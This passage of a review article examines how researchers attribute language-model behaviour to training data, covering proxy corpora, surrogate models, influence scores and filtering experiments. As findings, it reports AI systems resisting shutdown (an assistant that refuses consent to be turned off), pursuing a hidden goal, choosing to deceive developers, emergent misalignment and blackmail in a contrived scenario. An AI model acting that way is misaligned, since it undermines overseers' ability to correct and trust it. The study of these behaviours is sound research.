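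Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, made the idea measurable. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with parameters θ, they define the task's complexity as

C(T at δ | θ) is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use the model.

The program may contain a prompt, some compressed training examples or a small set of changes to the model's parameters. If a short program is enough, most of what the task requires must already be in the model. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest possible program, so the results are upper bounds from the shortest programs the team found.

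On a test of grade-school math, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on their own. One of these programs, only 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) long, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. This was the version of the model from the end of the first training stage, before mid-training added its synthetic math. The synthetic text still matters for harder problems, but much of the elementary skill was evidently there already. Pretraining was also essential, since the best score with any program on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was 1.1% before any training and 67.6% after pretraining.

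Pretrained models needed much longer programs to reach their best performance, from about 600 kilobytes for Olmo 3 7B to 6.2 gigabytes for the smaller SmolLM3. After post-training, program length made little difference beyond about one kilobyte. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes good performance possible and post-training makes it easy to reach. They acknowledge that the post-training data for both models included training material for the math test, which could explain part of the effect.

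Critics of the hypothesis point out that a few examples rarely bring a model to its best performance. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that whether a few examples are enough depends on the target score. A 151-kilobyte program got Olmo 3 32B to 78.4%, but much longer programs barely improved on that score, so reaching the maximum may take a lot more information.

A more serious problem with using this result to defend a proxy corpus is that a short program can make a large difference to behavior. If a model can already both flatter its users and correct them, choosing between the two takes one bit. Pretraining text may explain why the model can flatter, while post-training explains why it does. Both can count as causes under the removal test.

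Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, apply the selection argument to a model's character. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant. In one example, they started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about not revealing a secret goal, and the model continued with a goal of making paperclips. That goal is a stock example from writing about AI takeover, and they find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training would have encouraged it. Public writing about AI is therefore a sensible place to look for the source of such an output.

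They also cite evidence from inside the models. Tools that break a pretrained model's internal activity into recognizable features usually still work after post-training. One study found an internal direction that separates assistant-like characters from others, and the same direction exists in the pretrained versions of the models.

Marks and colleagues call it "very poorly understood" whether post-training only elicits existing abilities. They cite an experiment that supports the idea, in which models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were uncommon in pretraining data. But in another, small models seem to have learned to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch. They think the elicitation argument may weaken as developers scale up post-training, although they had not noticed their model's predictions of behavior getting any worse during 2025.

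*Represented but misread* (2026) also counts against the simple version of the hypothesis. It finds that post-training can leave a model's internal representation of a text largely intact but change how the model uses it to answer a question. The changes involved both early and final layers and affected the quality of the model's judgments. In some models, including a reasoning version of Olmo 3, less of the relevant information was available at the point where the model answers. Post-training can therefore change a judgment even when the knowledge behind it comes from pretraining.

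### Claims about kinds of text

The best experiment on kinds of text is *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026). The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on public web text, varying only the material about AI. One model had most of that material filtered out. Two others had extra synthetic documents, about 1% of the tokens, which showed AI systems behaving well for one model and badly for the other. The team gave each model scenarios with two possible actions and recorded how often it chose the misaligned one, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown.

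| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, questions based on articles | Misaligned choices, questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The filtered model comes close to the ideal test for a whole category of text. The filter flagged about 9% of the pretraining data, which the team replaced with other web text. Misaligned choices fell by 14 to 18 percentage points, and the team could measure this without identifying any responsible document. The textbook questions are also informative because the team wrote no synthetic documents to match them. Documents about well-behaved AI still had a large effect on the answers, but documents about badly behaved AI had none.

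The differences partly survived post-training, in which all the models went through the same fine-tuning and preference tuning. When a prompt also told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model with extra positive documents chose it 9% of the time. But the model that had seen extra documents about misaligned AI now did better than the ordinary model. A researcher who inferred its final behavior from its pretraining text would have expected it to do worse.

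This experiment supports claims about kinds of text, but it also shows how much a proxy can miss. The most effective material was synthetic and made up only 1% of the tokens. If a closed developer had added it, the model would behave very differently even though the public web corpus would look the same. This is realistic, since Marks and colleagues say that Anthropic has trained on stories of admirable AI behavior in a separate mid-training phase.

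### Substituting the model as well as the data

The evidence on surrogate models is also fairly encouraging. Zhang and colleagues retrained each target model on 50 random subsets of its training data and recorded how its outputs changed. They then measured the rank correlation between those changes and the changes predicted from a surrogate's attribution scores, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

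| Target | Surrogate | Size relative to target | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 (images) | Same design | 100% | 0.32 |
| | TinyResNet | 1.5% | 0.21 |
| | ResNet-18 | 231% | 0.10 |
| GPT-2 (text) | Same design | 100% | 0.17 |
| | DistilGPT2 | 66% | 0.16 |
| | TinyStories-GPT2-3M | 3% | 0.10 |

Even a very small relative of the target was useful as a surrogate, while the much larger ResNet-18 did badly because its structure differs from ResNet-9's, despite the similar name. Training the surrogate to imitate the target's outputs made almost no difference, so a surrogate whose outputs are closer to the target's isn't necessarily better for attribution.

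Outsiders can usually guess that a closed language model is a transformer, which helps them choose a similar surrogate. But the largest text model with results in the study had only 124 million parameters and was trained on fewer than 5,000 examples. Even a surrogate with exactly the right design scored only 0.17 on text, so another surrogate could match it and still perform poorly.

Zhang and colleagues also trained every surrogate on the target's own data, because they consider missing data more damaging to attribution than missing access to the model. They expect disclosure laws to help, and cite the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to publish detailed summaries of their training data. Researchers could use a summary to decide which kinds of text to look for, but they can't compute an influence score for a document they don't have.

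## The case that the nearest public text gets credit for missing data

Outsiders can't score a document they don't have, even though it may have shaped the model. Critics of proxy corpora argue that attribution methods then credit its effect to the closest public text, and that readers can't tell this from the results. The argument is mostly arithmetic, and all it assumes about a developer's undisclosed data is that some of it affected the behavior under study. How the error arises depends on the method.

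### Search always has a winner

Let P be the proxy corpus, q the model's output, and s(d, q) a measure of how closely a document d resembles that output. A resemblance search returns

top(q) = the document d in P with the highest s(d, q).

Every corpus has a document with the highest score, even if that score is low and the developer never used the document. If the true source is absent, the document with the next-highest score ranks first, and the results look much the same.

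Because OLMoTrace keeps a quota of matches, it can return many even when none is distinctive. The programmer Simon Willison tried it on a false biography that an Olmo 3 model had written. None of the highlighted documents looked relevant to him, although the tool searched the model's full training data. A reader can spot a mismatch that obvious, but it is much harder to spot when the wrong document is on the right subject.

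*Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) measured a similar problem with image generators. The researchers trained a classifier to identify which of 17 generators had made a picture, then also tested it on pictures from 10 generators it had never seen. It identified the known generators with 95.8% accuracy and usually had low confidence on pictures from the unseen ones, which made them detectable. Detection was worst for fine-tuned variants of a known generator, which the classifier confidently attributed to a related generator it knew. If text search has the same weakness, its errors will be hardest to notice when a public text closely resembles the missing source.

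Percentages make the problem worse. Many people would like to turn scores into shares of credit, and the obvious way is to divide each score by the total:

share(d) = s(d, q) / (sum of the scores of all documents in P).

These shares add up to 100% even when documents are missing. Suppose a licensed article scores 0.9 and two public pages score 0.6 and 0.3. With all three documents included, the shares are 50%, 33% and 17%. Without the article, the two pages get 67% and 33%. In general, if missing documents account for a fraction m of the total score, every public share is too large by a factor of 1/(1 − m), and the outsider cannot calculate m.

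Sony's researchers have built a tool that gives such percentages for music. heise online's *Sony technology identifies original songs in AI-generated music* repeats an example from Nikkei Asia in which a generated song is 30% Beatles and 10% Queen. These figures add up to only 40%, so the tool may leave some credit unassigned, which would be better than scaling the shares to total 100%. Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Group develops tech to track original music in AI-generated songs (report)* describes two modes. If the AI developer cooperates, Sony connects to the developer's system and gets the training data. If not, the tool compares the generated song with existing ones. SoundGuys reports that rights holders could use the results to collect royalties. Without the developer's cooperation, however, a song could earn a share because it sounds similar, even if the developer never trained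 on it.

### Influence scores for documents the model never saw

Influence scores are supposed to avoid this weakness because they estimate a document's effect on the model. But removing a document that the developer never used has zero effect, because the training data stays the same, so an influence score for that document estimates something other than the effect of removing it.

The influence score of the same document usually isn't zero. The formula uses the document's gradient, which a researcher can compute for any text, even text written after the model was trained. No term in the formula depends on whether the model trained on the document.

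Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, ask how the model would change if a given sequence "were added to the training set". When the model has trained on a document, giving it slightly more weight has roughly the opposite effect of giving it slightly less, so the influence score also gives some indication of what removing the document would do. A document the model never saw can't be removed, so a high score predicts only what training on it would do.

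The size of the gradient is a weak clue about which case applies, since models tend to predict their training text better than new text, and better predictions usually mean smaller gradients. Some methods discard this clue. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) scales all gradients to the same length so that a few very large ones don't dominate the ranking.

A defender of proxy corpora could reply that the prediction is still useful. If training on a public story about a rebellious robot would make an output more likely, then similar stories in the real training data probably did too. That may well be right, but the influence score provides no evidence for the inference from the public story to undisclosed ones like it. That inference relies on resemblance between texts, as a search does.

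Missing data can be a problem even for a developer's own researchers. Grosse and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, studied an AI assistant that refused to consent to being shut down because it enjoyed "living and learning". For a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential text they found was a science-fiction passage in which a ship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay, and another top result described a man close to death in a desert. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top results only shared phrases with the answer, such as "continue existing", and one was about Anglican bishops in colonial America.

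The larger model's results offer a compelling explanation of the refusal, but they leave out the fine-tuning that the assistant had undergone. Grosse and colleagues computed influence only for pretrained models and searched only a fraction of the pretraining text. They name the missing fine-tuning stage as a limitation. If the examples or preferences used in fine-tuning had taught the assistant to talk about its own wishes, this analysis could not have credited them, and the Hal passage could still have ranked first.

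Sindlinger and colleagues tested how reliable influence scores are when all the training data is available. They trained small models on Wikipedia with and without the sentences that support particular facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. For facts that a model learned only when those sentences were present, an average of 19% of the ten most influential sentences mentioned both entities, and 66% mentioned only one, such as Warsaw but not Poland. Very short fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." were also common, which the team blames on scaling the gradients.

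Some of the one-entity sentences probably helped the model a little, but the pattern makes a missing source hard to notice. If all the sentences that mention both entities were in a private encyclopedia, a typical top ten would lose about two entries, and their replacements would resemble the other eight. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken influence estimates can lead to unfair compensation and undeserved blame.

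### A surrogate can only credit its own training data

In practice, outsiders can train or choose only surrogates that learned from public data. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, give a general formula that covers most methods of valuing data:

Value(x) = the sum, over every subset S of D that leaves out x, of w × (v(S with x) − v(S)).

Here D is the training set, x is one example in it, v(S) is the behavior of a model trained on S, and w is a weight that depends on the method. The best-known choice of weights gives the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort. It averages what x adds over every order in which the examples could be added. The values of all the examples sum to v(D) − v(nothing), the total effect of training.

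For a surrogate trained on the proxy corpus, D becomes P. The sum no longer has a term for any hidden document, so it attributes all of the surrogate's behavior to the public documents. Choe and colleagues say that fair valuation requires scores for all the training data. They mention this because calculating so many gradients takes a lot of compute, but compute hardly matters for an outsider, since part of the data isn't available at any price.

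A surrogate can produce attribution scores for a behavior it doesn't show. The usual procedure takes text that the closed model wrote and computes its gradient in the surrogate. If the surrogate would almost never write such text, its prediction error is high, but the error still has a gradient, and every public document still gets a score. Zhang and colleagues computed attribution scores from untrained models, and the scores were still somewhat informative about the trained target. This helps researchers who have the right data and little computing power. It also means that a sensible-looking ranking is no evidence that the surrogate learned the behavior, let alone from the same text as the closed model.

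The surrogates in these tests always had the target's own training data, so the encouraging results show only that an outsider who has that data can use another model in place of the target.

### A worked example

A two-document example shows all of these errors in numbers. Suppose the behavior is flattery, and the model's training data includes h, a hidden set of flattering answers, and p, a public page about giving honest feedback. The query q is a user asking what the model thinks of a poem. Document h has a value of 1 because it fully shows the behavior, and p has a value of 0 because it doesn't show it.

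We can treat the model as a kernel regression, which predicts the value at a new point from its similarity to the training points. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) uses a version of this to approximate trained neural networks, measuring the similarity of two inputs by how closely the network's gradients for them line up. The example, with two documents and a query, is far simpler than a language model, so it shows which errors are possible but not how large they usually are.

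The similarities are 0.9 between q and h, 0.6 between q and p, and 0.5 between p and h. Each item has a similarity of 1 to itself. The model's output at q is

f(q) = w_p × (value of p) + w_h × (value of h),

where the weights w_p and w_h solve two equations:

w_p + 0.5 w_h = 0.6

0.5 w_p + w_h = 0.9

The right-hand sides are the similarities of q to p and to h. The 0.5 on the left accounts for the overlap between p and h, which keeps the same evidence from being counted twice. The solution is w_p = 0.2 and w_h = 0.8. With only one training document, its weight is its similarity to q.

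| Trained on | Output at q |
|---|---|
| p and h | 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |
| p only | 0.6 × 0 = 0 |
| h only | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |

The removal effect of h is 0.8 − 0 = 0.8, so h accounts for all of the flattery. The removal effect of p is 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, so p slightly reduced it. But a search of public text ranks p first, with a fairly high similarity of 0.6. If the tool scales its scores to sum to 100%, p gets all the credit for a behavior that it reduced.

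The sign is negative because training on p lowers the model's output at q. A model trained only on h would output 0.5 at p, because h and p have a similarity of 0.5. Training on p corrects that to 0, and a fifth of the correction carries over to q, changing the output there by 0.2 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.1. A page on the same topic as the real source can therefore be a counterexample to it, and a search for similar text will find such pages as readily as it finds the real causes.

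A surrogate trained only on p outputs 0 at q, meaning it never flatters anyone, so a researcher who checked its behavior would have good reason to distrust its attributions. The error is harder to catch if the public page contains a little flattery. If the value of p is 0.2 instead of 0, the surrogate outputs 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, all of it due to p, its only document. The real model outputs 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.84 with p and 0.9 without it. The removal effect of p is therefore +0.12 in the surrogate and −0.06 in the real model, so even the sign of the surrogate's effect is wrong.

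The Shapley value gives p more credit, but still far less than it gets in the surrogate. Adding p first contributes 0.12 and adding it after h subtracts 0.06, for an average of 0.03. That is under 4% of the real model's 0.84, compared with 100% in the surrogate.

Tailor and colleagues propose a different measure, which scores training examples by how much they reduce the model's uncertainty about its answer. This measure also shows the overlap between p and h. Suppose the uncertainty at q, measured as a variance, is 1 before any training. Training on p alone reduces it to 0.64, so p looks quite informative. But training on h alone reduces it to 0.19, and adding p after that reduces it only to 0.16. Most of the information p seemed to contribute was already in h.

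They also prove that, in the limit of extremely noisy training values, each example provides so little information that overlap becomes negligible, and the score of a set of examples depends only on their similarity to the query. Resemblance search would still be wrong in this limit, because h is more similar to q than p is and would rank first, but the search doesn't have h.

### The same error in regression

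Statisticians have had a formula for this problem since the 1930s. They call it Cochran's formula, and economists call it omitted-variable bias, according to *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron-Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding* (2022). The formula applies to studies that look for a relation between a model's behavior and the amount of public text on many topics.

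Suppose that the strength of a behavior on each topic depends on the amounts of public and hidden text about it. The researcher can count only the public text and fits a straight line through the results. The slope of that line is

b = βp + βh·δ.

- b is the apparent effect of public text, meaning the change in behavior that goes with one more unit of it when the researcher ignores hidden text.
- βp is the true effect of one more unit of public text when the amount of hidden text stays the same.
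- βh is the true effect of one more unit of hidden text when the amount of public text stays the same.
- δ is the extra amount of hidden text that tends to accompany one more unit of public text.

The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows that the bias is the product βh·δ. If βp = 0.1, βh = 0.8 and δ = 0.5, the apparent effect is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5, five times the true one. A larger sample won't remove the bias, because it only makes the estimate of 0.5 more precise.

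The flattery example follows the same rule. The weight of p rose from 0.2 when the model had both documents to 0.6 (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) when it had only p.

Researchers often can't measure the bias but can work out its direction. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) describes the common practice of "signing" the bias by reasoning about its two components. For licensed news and books, δ is probably positive, because famous people and events get more coverage of every kind. If the hidden text also encourages the behavior, public text will look more important than it is. For synthetic data, δ could be negative, since a developer may order most of it for topics the web covers badly. With δ = −0.5, the same true effects give b = 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, so public text appears to suppress the behavior even though it slightly encourages it.

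An apparent effect of 0.5 is entirely spurious if βh·δ = 0.5. Public data can't rule that out, because both factors involve text that the researcher has never seen. A sensitivity analysis can show how strongly the hidden text would have to be related to both the behavior and the public text to explain the result away, and readers can then judge whether that is plausible.

Correlations like the one between GPT-4's counting accuracy and the frequency of numbers in C4 are still useful for prediction despite this criticism. The slope b is the right number for predicting behavior on a new topic, as long as hidden and public text keep the same relation to each other. But a claim that the public text caused the behavior is a claim about what would happen if the developer removed that text, and b doesn't measure that.

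### What the public corpus has in place of the missing item

How misleading the result is depends on what the proxy corpus does contain.

Sometimes the missing item has a public copy, such as a licensed article that someone reposted on a blog. A search will probably find the copy, which contains the same words the model learned from. In the flattery example, an exact public copy of h would have a similarity of 0.9 to q, and a surrogate trained on it alone would output 0.9, just like a model trained on h. Attribution to the copy identifies the content correctly but not where the model got it. If the developer used only the licensed version, the blog post has a removal effect of zero, and its owner has no claim to be paid.

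Finding a copy of a text in training data still doesn't settle how the model used it. Anthropic analyzed how Claude adds 36 and 59 and described a complex internal process. Ai2 then searched its own training data and found the same sum several times with the answer, 95. GeekWire reported that Claude had possibly, or even probably, repeated an answer it had seen, since many models are trained on similar data. A sum this simple is very likely in Claude's training data too, so missing data is a minor problem here. But Ai2's finding shows only that Claude could have memorized the answer, which doesn't refute Anthropic's analysis of what happened inside the model.

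In other cases the corpus has only text on the same topic. The flattery example is one of these cases, which are the most dangerous because the result looks right. *LMD3* (Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues, 2024) shows why exact copies are easier to deal with. The team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on data to which they had added 1,000 questions from a standard test, as paraphrases, exact copies or both. Paraphrases alone improved the model's accuracy on those questions, and adding an exact copy improved it further. The team also measured how dense the training data was around each test question. By this measure, the leaked questions stood out sharply from the rest when the data contained exact copies. They stood out less when it contained only paraphrases, although the model had learned from those too.

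The same team then compared a 6.9-billion-parameter model with its actual pretraining data, a version of The Pile. The model predicted a text slightly better when the 1,000 nearest training passages were close to it. When the team measured closeness to a random sample of the data instead, the relation reversed. Closeness to the nearest passages evidently affects prediction differently from closeness to training text in general, and researchers whose proxy corpus lacks the nearest passages end up measuring more of the general closeness.

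Finally, there may be no public text that resembles the missing item. This case is often the least misleading. A search that reports raw scores will show that the best match is weak, and a sensible reader will conclude that the source is somewhere else. In the regression, δ is close to zero, so b is close to βp and the estimate for public text is about right. The effect of the hidden data shows up as unexplained variation. Tools that report only ranks or shares are the ones that mislead, because they make a weak best match look the same as a strong one.

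### A wrong knowledge cutoff

Ai2 found a good example in its own data after a model gave a false knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data is supposed to end. OLMoTrace traced the error to examples in the fine-tuning data, according to The Decoder's *Everyone can now trace language model outputs back to their training data*. Jiacheng Liu, the tool's lead researcher, told VentureBeat more generally that it had shown some of OLMo 2's post-training data was "not good", and that his team was already using it to improve the data.

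Nobody seems to have retrained the model without these examples to confirm they were the cause. The explanation is still very plausible, because fine-tuning directly teaches a model what to answer when a user asks about it.

An index of web pages would not have contained those examples. But many web pages discuss the knowledge cutoffs of ChatGPT and other assistants, so a web-only search would very likely have found one with similar wording, perhaps even the same date. A researcher who trusted that result might have advised Ai2 to filter such pages out of the pretraining data. Ai2 could have followed the advice, paid for a new pretraining run, fine-tuned the model on the same faulty examples, and got the same wrong date.

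## The case that even the full training data would not reveal the cause

Ai2 could trace its model's false knowledge cutoff because it had all of its training data and because the likely fault lay in a few examples on exactly that subject. Some researchers suspect that such cases are the exception. On this third view, missing data is a secondary problem, since attribution often fails even when the data is complete. The main evidence comes from experiments in 2026 in which researchers had the training data, ranked it with good methods, and checked the ranking by retraining the model or by planting a cause themselves. The experiments showed that Liu and colleagues' warning not to treat OLMoTrace's matches as causes also applies to much more elaborate methods.

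### Filtering OLMo's fine-tuning data

An obvious way to remove a model's unwanted habit is to find the training examples that teach it, delete them and retrain. Rosser and Lee (2026) tried this in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a study posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. After Olmo 3's mid-training, they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of one of Ai2's fine-tuning sets. To save compute, they trained only a small set of added parameters.

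They chose seven habits that the model showed more strongly after fine-tuning. These included bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They then scored every training example for each habit in four ways:

- A probe, which is a simple classifier, looked for signs of the habit in the model's internal activity.
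- Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, read each example and rated it against a rubric.
- An activation method compared how fine-tuning shifted the model's internal activity on the example and on prompts that bring out the habit.
- EK-FAC, the method behind Grosse and colleagues' influence scores, used gradients.

Rosser and Lee deleted the top-scored 10% of examples, retrained, and compared the result with deleting 10% at random. Except for refusal, the targeted deletions did no better than the random ones. The one apparent success, on citing ethical frameworks, came from a model that had barely learned to act as an assistant. Deleting 25% helped little more. Only about 0.2% of the examples contain "valid" along with a word like "feelings" or "concern", yet deleting the top-scored 10%, fifty times as many, did not make the model validate feelings any less.

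The scoring methods do work when the cause is concentrated. Training on bad advice in one area can make a model behave badly in others, an effect called emergent misalignment. To test the methods on this effect, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, then used each method to select 6,000 examples to delete.

| Method | Share of the risky examples deleted | Misaligned answers after retraining |
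|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activation method | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 0% |

A model trained only on coding problems, or only on science and reasoning problems, still picked up every habit except refusal, although it used bold text and validated feelings less than the fully fine-tuned model. Programming exercises alone were enough to make the model present both sides of an argument, and someone searching the training data for the source of that habit would be unlikely to look there.

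Rosser and Lee favor the explanation that the model had already learned most of these habits in mid-training, as parts of an assistant character, and that almost any fine-tuning on an assistant's answers brings out that character. If so, the study supports the third view less than it seems to. They scored only the fine-tuning data, so even though the model is open, the responsible examples may have been in mid-training data they never searched.

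To test whether mid-training explained the failure, the researchers repeated part of the experiment on the version of Olmo 3 from before mid-training. Filtering worked somewhat better, especially for the habit of validating feelings, but still less well than they had expected. Mid-training probably explains some of the failure but not all of it. The small-scale fine-tuning also makes the results harder to interpret. Their model gave a usable assistant's answer only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for Ai2's published version, so some of the apparent habits may just reflect a model learning to answer questions at all.

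### When many examples are each enough

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) describes a cleaner test of why deletion fails. The company's interpretability team fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Ai2's fine-tuning set for Olmo 3. The fine-tuned model often doubted that the year was 2026 when a larger Gemini model had written the answers, but this doubt largely disappeared when the answers came from Ai2's set.

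The team then identified the 734 prompts for which either answer mentioned a date. Dropping those prompts from the Gemini-written set had almost no effect. Replacing Gemini's answers to them with Ai2's removed the trait, even though Gemini had written all the other answers. The same happened with a tendency to commit blackmail in a contrived scenario, this time using 540 prompts that led to role-play. Apparently the other Gemini answers were enough to produce each trait when the most relevant ones were dropped, but not enough to outweigh examples of different behavior.

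The removal effect is a poor guide to causes in this situation. Suppose a training set contains n groups of examples, and any one group is enough to produce a habit of strength 1. Removing a single group changes nothing:

removal effect of one group = 1 − 1 = 0.

Removing all n groups lowers the habit from 1 to 0. The Shapley value gives each group 1/n, because a group adds to the habit only when it is added first. With 50 groups, each gets 0.02. Both calculations are correct and all the data is available in this example, but no single group is the cause.

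*From Reweighting to Rewriting* reports a similar contrast between deleting examples and changing them. The team used influence scores to look for the fine-tuning examples that did most to teach OLMo 2 7B to refuse unsafe requests, and selected 2.5% of the set. On HarmBench, which tests such refusals, the ordinary model scored 0.84. The score was 0.83 after the selected examples were deleted and 0.81 after random ones were deleted. When the team instead kept the selected prompts and rewrote the answers to teach the opposite behavior, the score fell to 0.42, compared with 0.63 for rewriting random examples.

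The influence scores had therefore identified examples that matter in some sense. But rewriting the answers also teaches the model something new, so a large effect shows that these prompts are a good place to change the model without showing that their original answers caused its earlier behavior.

### Mistaking a large gradient for a cause

Few studies have tested attribution methods in reinforcement learning. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) presents BehaviorTrace, a test in which the cause of a behavior is known because it was planted. (A rollout is one answer that the model writes during training.) The model learned to produce the meaningless string "QZXBT" when a prompt contained the made-up word "frobnitz". Fine-tuning on ten examples first gave a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model a weak form of this habit. Then, during the first 200 of 1,000 training steps, a hidden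 bonus rewarded some of the answers that contained the string. An attribution method should find those rewarded answers.

Nautiyal ranked the answers with several gradient methods aimed at the behavior. A control ranking used only the size of the gradient, with no information about which behavior was under study. The table gives the share of true causes among the top-ranked answers, counting as many answers as there are true causes.

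| Ranking | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Best targeted method | 0.404 | 0.392 | 0.421 |

Gradient size alone did 4.2 to 4.5 times as well as chance, and it beat the best targeted method in two of the three runs. This is because the training algorithm compares several answers to the same prompt and updates the model based on differences in their rewards. If all the answers get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. The hidden bonus created differences, so the steps that included it tended to have large gradients. The methods had therefore detected only when the model was learning. Within the steps where it did learn, no ranking differed from chance by more than about 0.03. Much of that failure was unavoidable, because the answers in a step shared one combined gradient and no method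 could tell them apart.

Nautiyal therefore also computed a separate gradient for each answer, using fresh answers from a saved version of each model. The next confound was fluency, the probability the model assigned to an answer. Fluency predicted which answers contained the string at least as well as any gradient method. After a correction for fluency, the main targeted method scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in the three runs, where 0.5 is chance. Gradient size scored 0.73, 0.52 and 0.74. When Nautiyal drew new answers from the second run's model, the targeted score fell from 0.62 to 0.53. A researcher with only one run could easily have published either a success or a failure by chance.

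This is one small model with one artificial habit, so the exact numbers may not carry over. But the habit was easy to trace by other means, since a plain text search for the string would have found nearly all the causes. Encouragingly, the gradient of the string itself, measured where it occurred in real answers, pointed in the right direction in all three runs. The signal disappeared only when Nautiyal took the gradient of the whole answer. Yu and colleagues found the same kind of dilution in ordinary documents.

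### Text that resembles an answer without supporting it

Factual answers seem like a simpler case, because a document either contains the fact or doesn't. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tested whether methods can distinguish documents that contain the fact from those that don't. They generated 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented people, places and events, and further trained nine open models on them. They also wrote "anti-documents", which keep an article's subject, names and much of its wording but delete or change the facts needed to answer the test questions. Like the public page in the flattery example, an anti-document is on the right topic but doesn't support the output.

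A method succeeded if its top ten documents included at least one with the right facts. For each model and type of question, Li and colleagues compared the best of eleven search methods with a ranker they had trained for the task.

| How they asked the question | Best search method | Trained ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 59.2% |
| Indirectly | 12.0% | 17.7% |
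| Average of all five versions | 37.3% | 52.2% |

Even the trained ranker missed the source almost half the time, although every source was in the collection. It also had two advantages that nobody outside a closed developer could get: training on other articles with known answers, with anti-documents as examples of mistakes, and access to the target model's internal activity.

Li and colleagues caution that a document's high rank does not definitively show that it caused the model's answer. They did not retrain the models without the articles, so the benchmark measures whether a method can find a document that contains the fact. Finding such a document is a necessary step toward identifying the cause of a factual answer, and the search methods usually failed to do it.

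Influence scores can also rank training data highly because of a surface resemblance to the test question. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) looked for the data that had given a model a malicious trait. For one test question, the top results from standard influence scores were about legal terms and tax relief, which the question happened to mention. The team then replaced the question with a direction in the model's internal activity that represents the trait. The top results were now about oppression, crime and conspiracy theories, and came mostly from the harmful training data. Attribution evidently goes wrong partly because researchers have been asking about particular words when they wanted to know about a trait.

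### Causes that researchers did find

The causes may still be discoverable despite these failures. Nautiyal had checked the planted cause by retraining in an earlier, closely matched setup where the bonus lasted throughout training. Removing the rewarded answers lowered the share of test prompts that triggered the string by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 in three runs, while removing an equal number of random answers lowered it by 0.00 each time. The cause was in the training records, but the gradient rankings were too crude to identify it.

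In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri traced a change in a model's behavior to a cause that nobody had planted. Goodfire is a company that studies how models work internally. After preference tuning, OLMo 2 7B complied with certain requests that it had refused before the tuning. Xiao and Aranguri measured how the model's internal activity differed between the new answers and the old ones, and averaged these differences into a single direction. They then computed the same difference between the preferred and rejected answers in each of the 378,000 preference pairs, and ranked the pairs by how closely their difference matched that direction.

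Retraining confirmed the ranking. Deleting the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, cut the unwanted behavior by 63%. Keeping those pairs but swapping the better and worse answers cut it by 78%, though math performance fell slightly. Twenty models had written the answers in the dataset, and leaving out the four worst cut the behavior by 84%. The method worked better than both a gradient method and a model that read and scored the pairs when each was used to delete 30,000 pairs. Its ranking cost about $30 to compute, compared with $320 and $500 for the alternatives.

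This result is fairly easy to reconcile with Rosser and Lee's. Xiao and Aranguri reduced a failure to refuse, and refusal was the one habit that Rosser and Lee could filter. Rosser and Lee also restored it in a model trained only on code by adding the top-scored refusal examples. Refusal depends on fairly specific examples, while a general style of answering can come from almost anything an assistant writes. Preference pairs may also be easier to trace, because each contains an explicit contrast between two answers.

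Better scoring can also find influential documents that older scores missed in the same training data. Yu and colleagues changed the error function used to compute gradients, then deleted the documents ranked highest for a separate benchmark of factual knowledge and retrained the model. With TRAK, the resulting drop in accuracy rose from 8% to 40%. With EK-FAC and both of their changes, it rose from 30% to 46%.

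A further limit comes from chance. Two training runs on identical data can produce different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the data are random. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, separate this from the errors that a better method could fix:

expected squared error = (prediction − average outcome)² + variance between runs.

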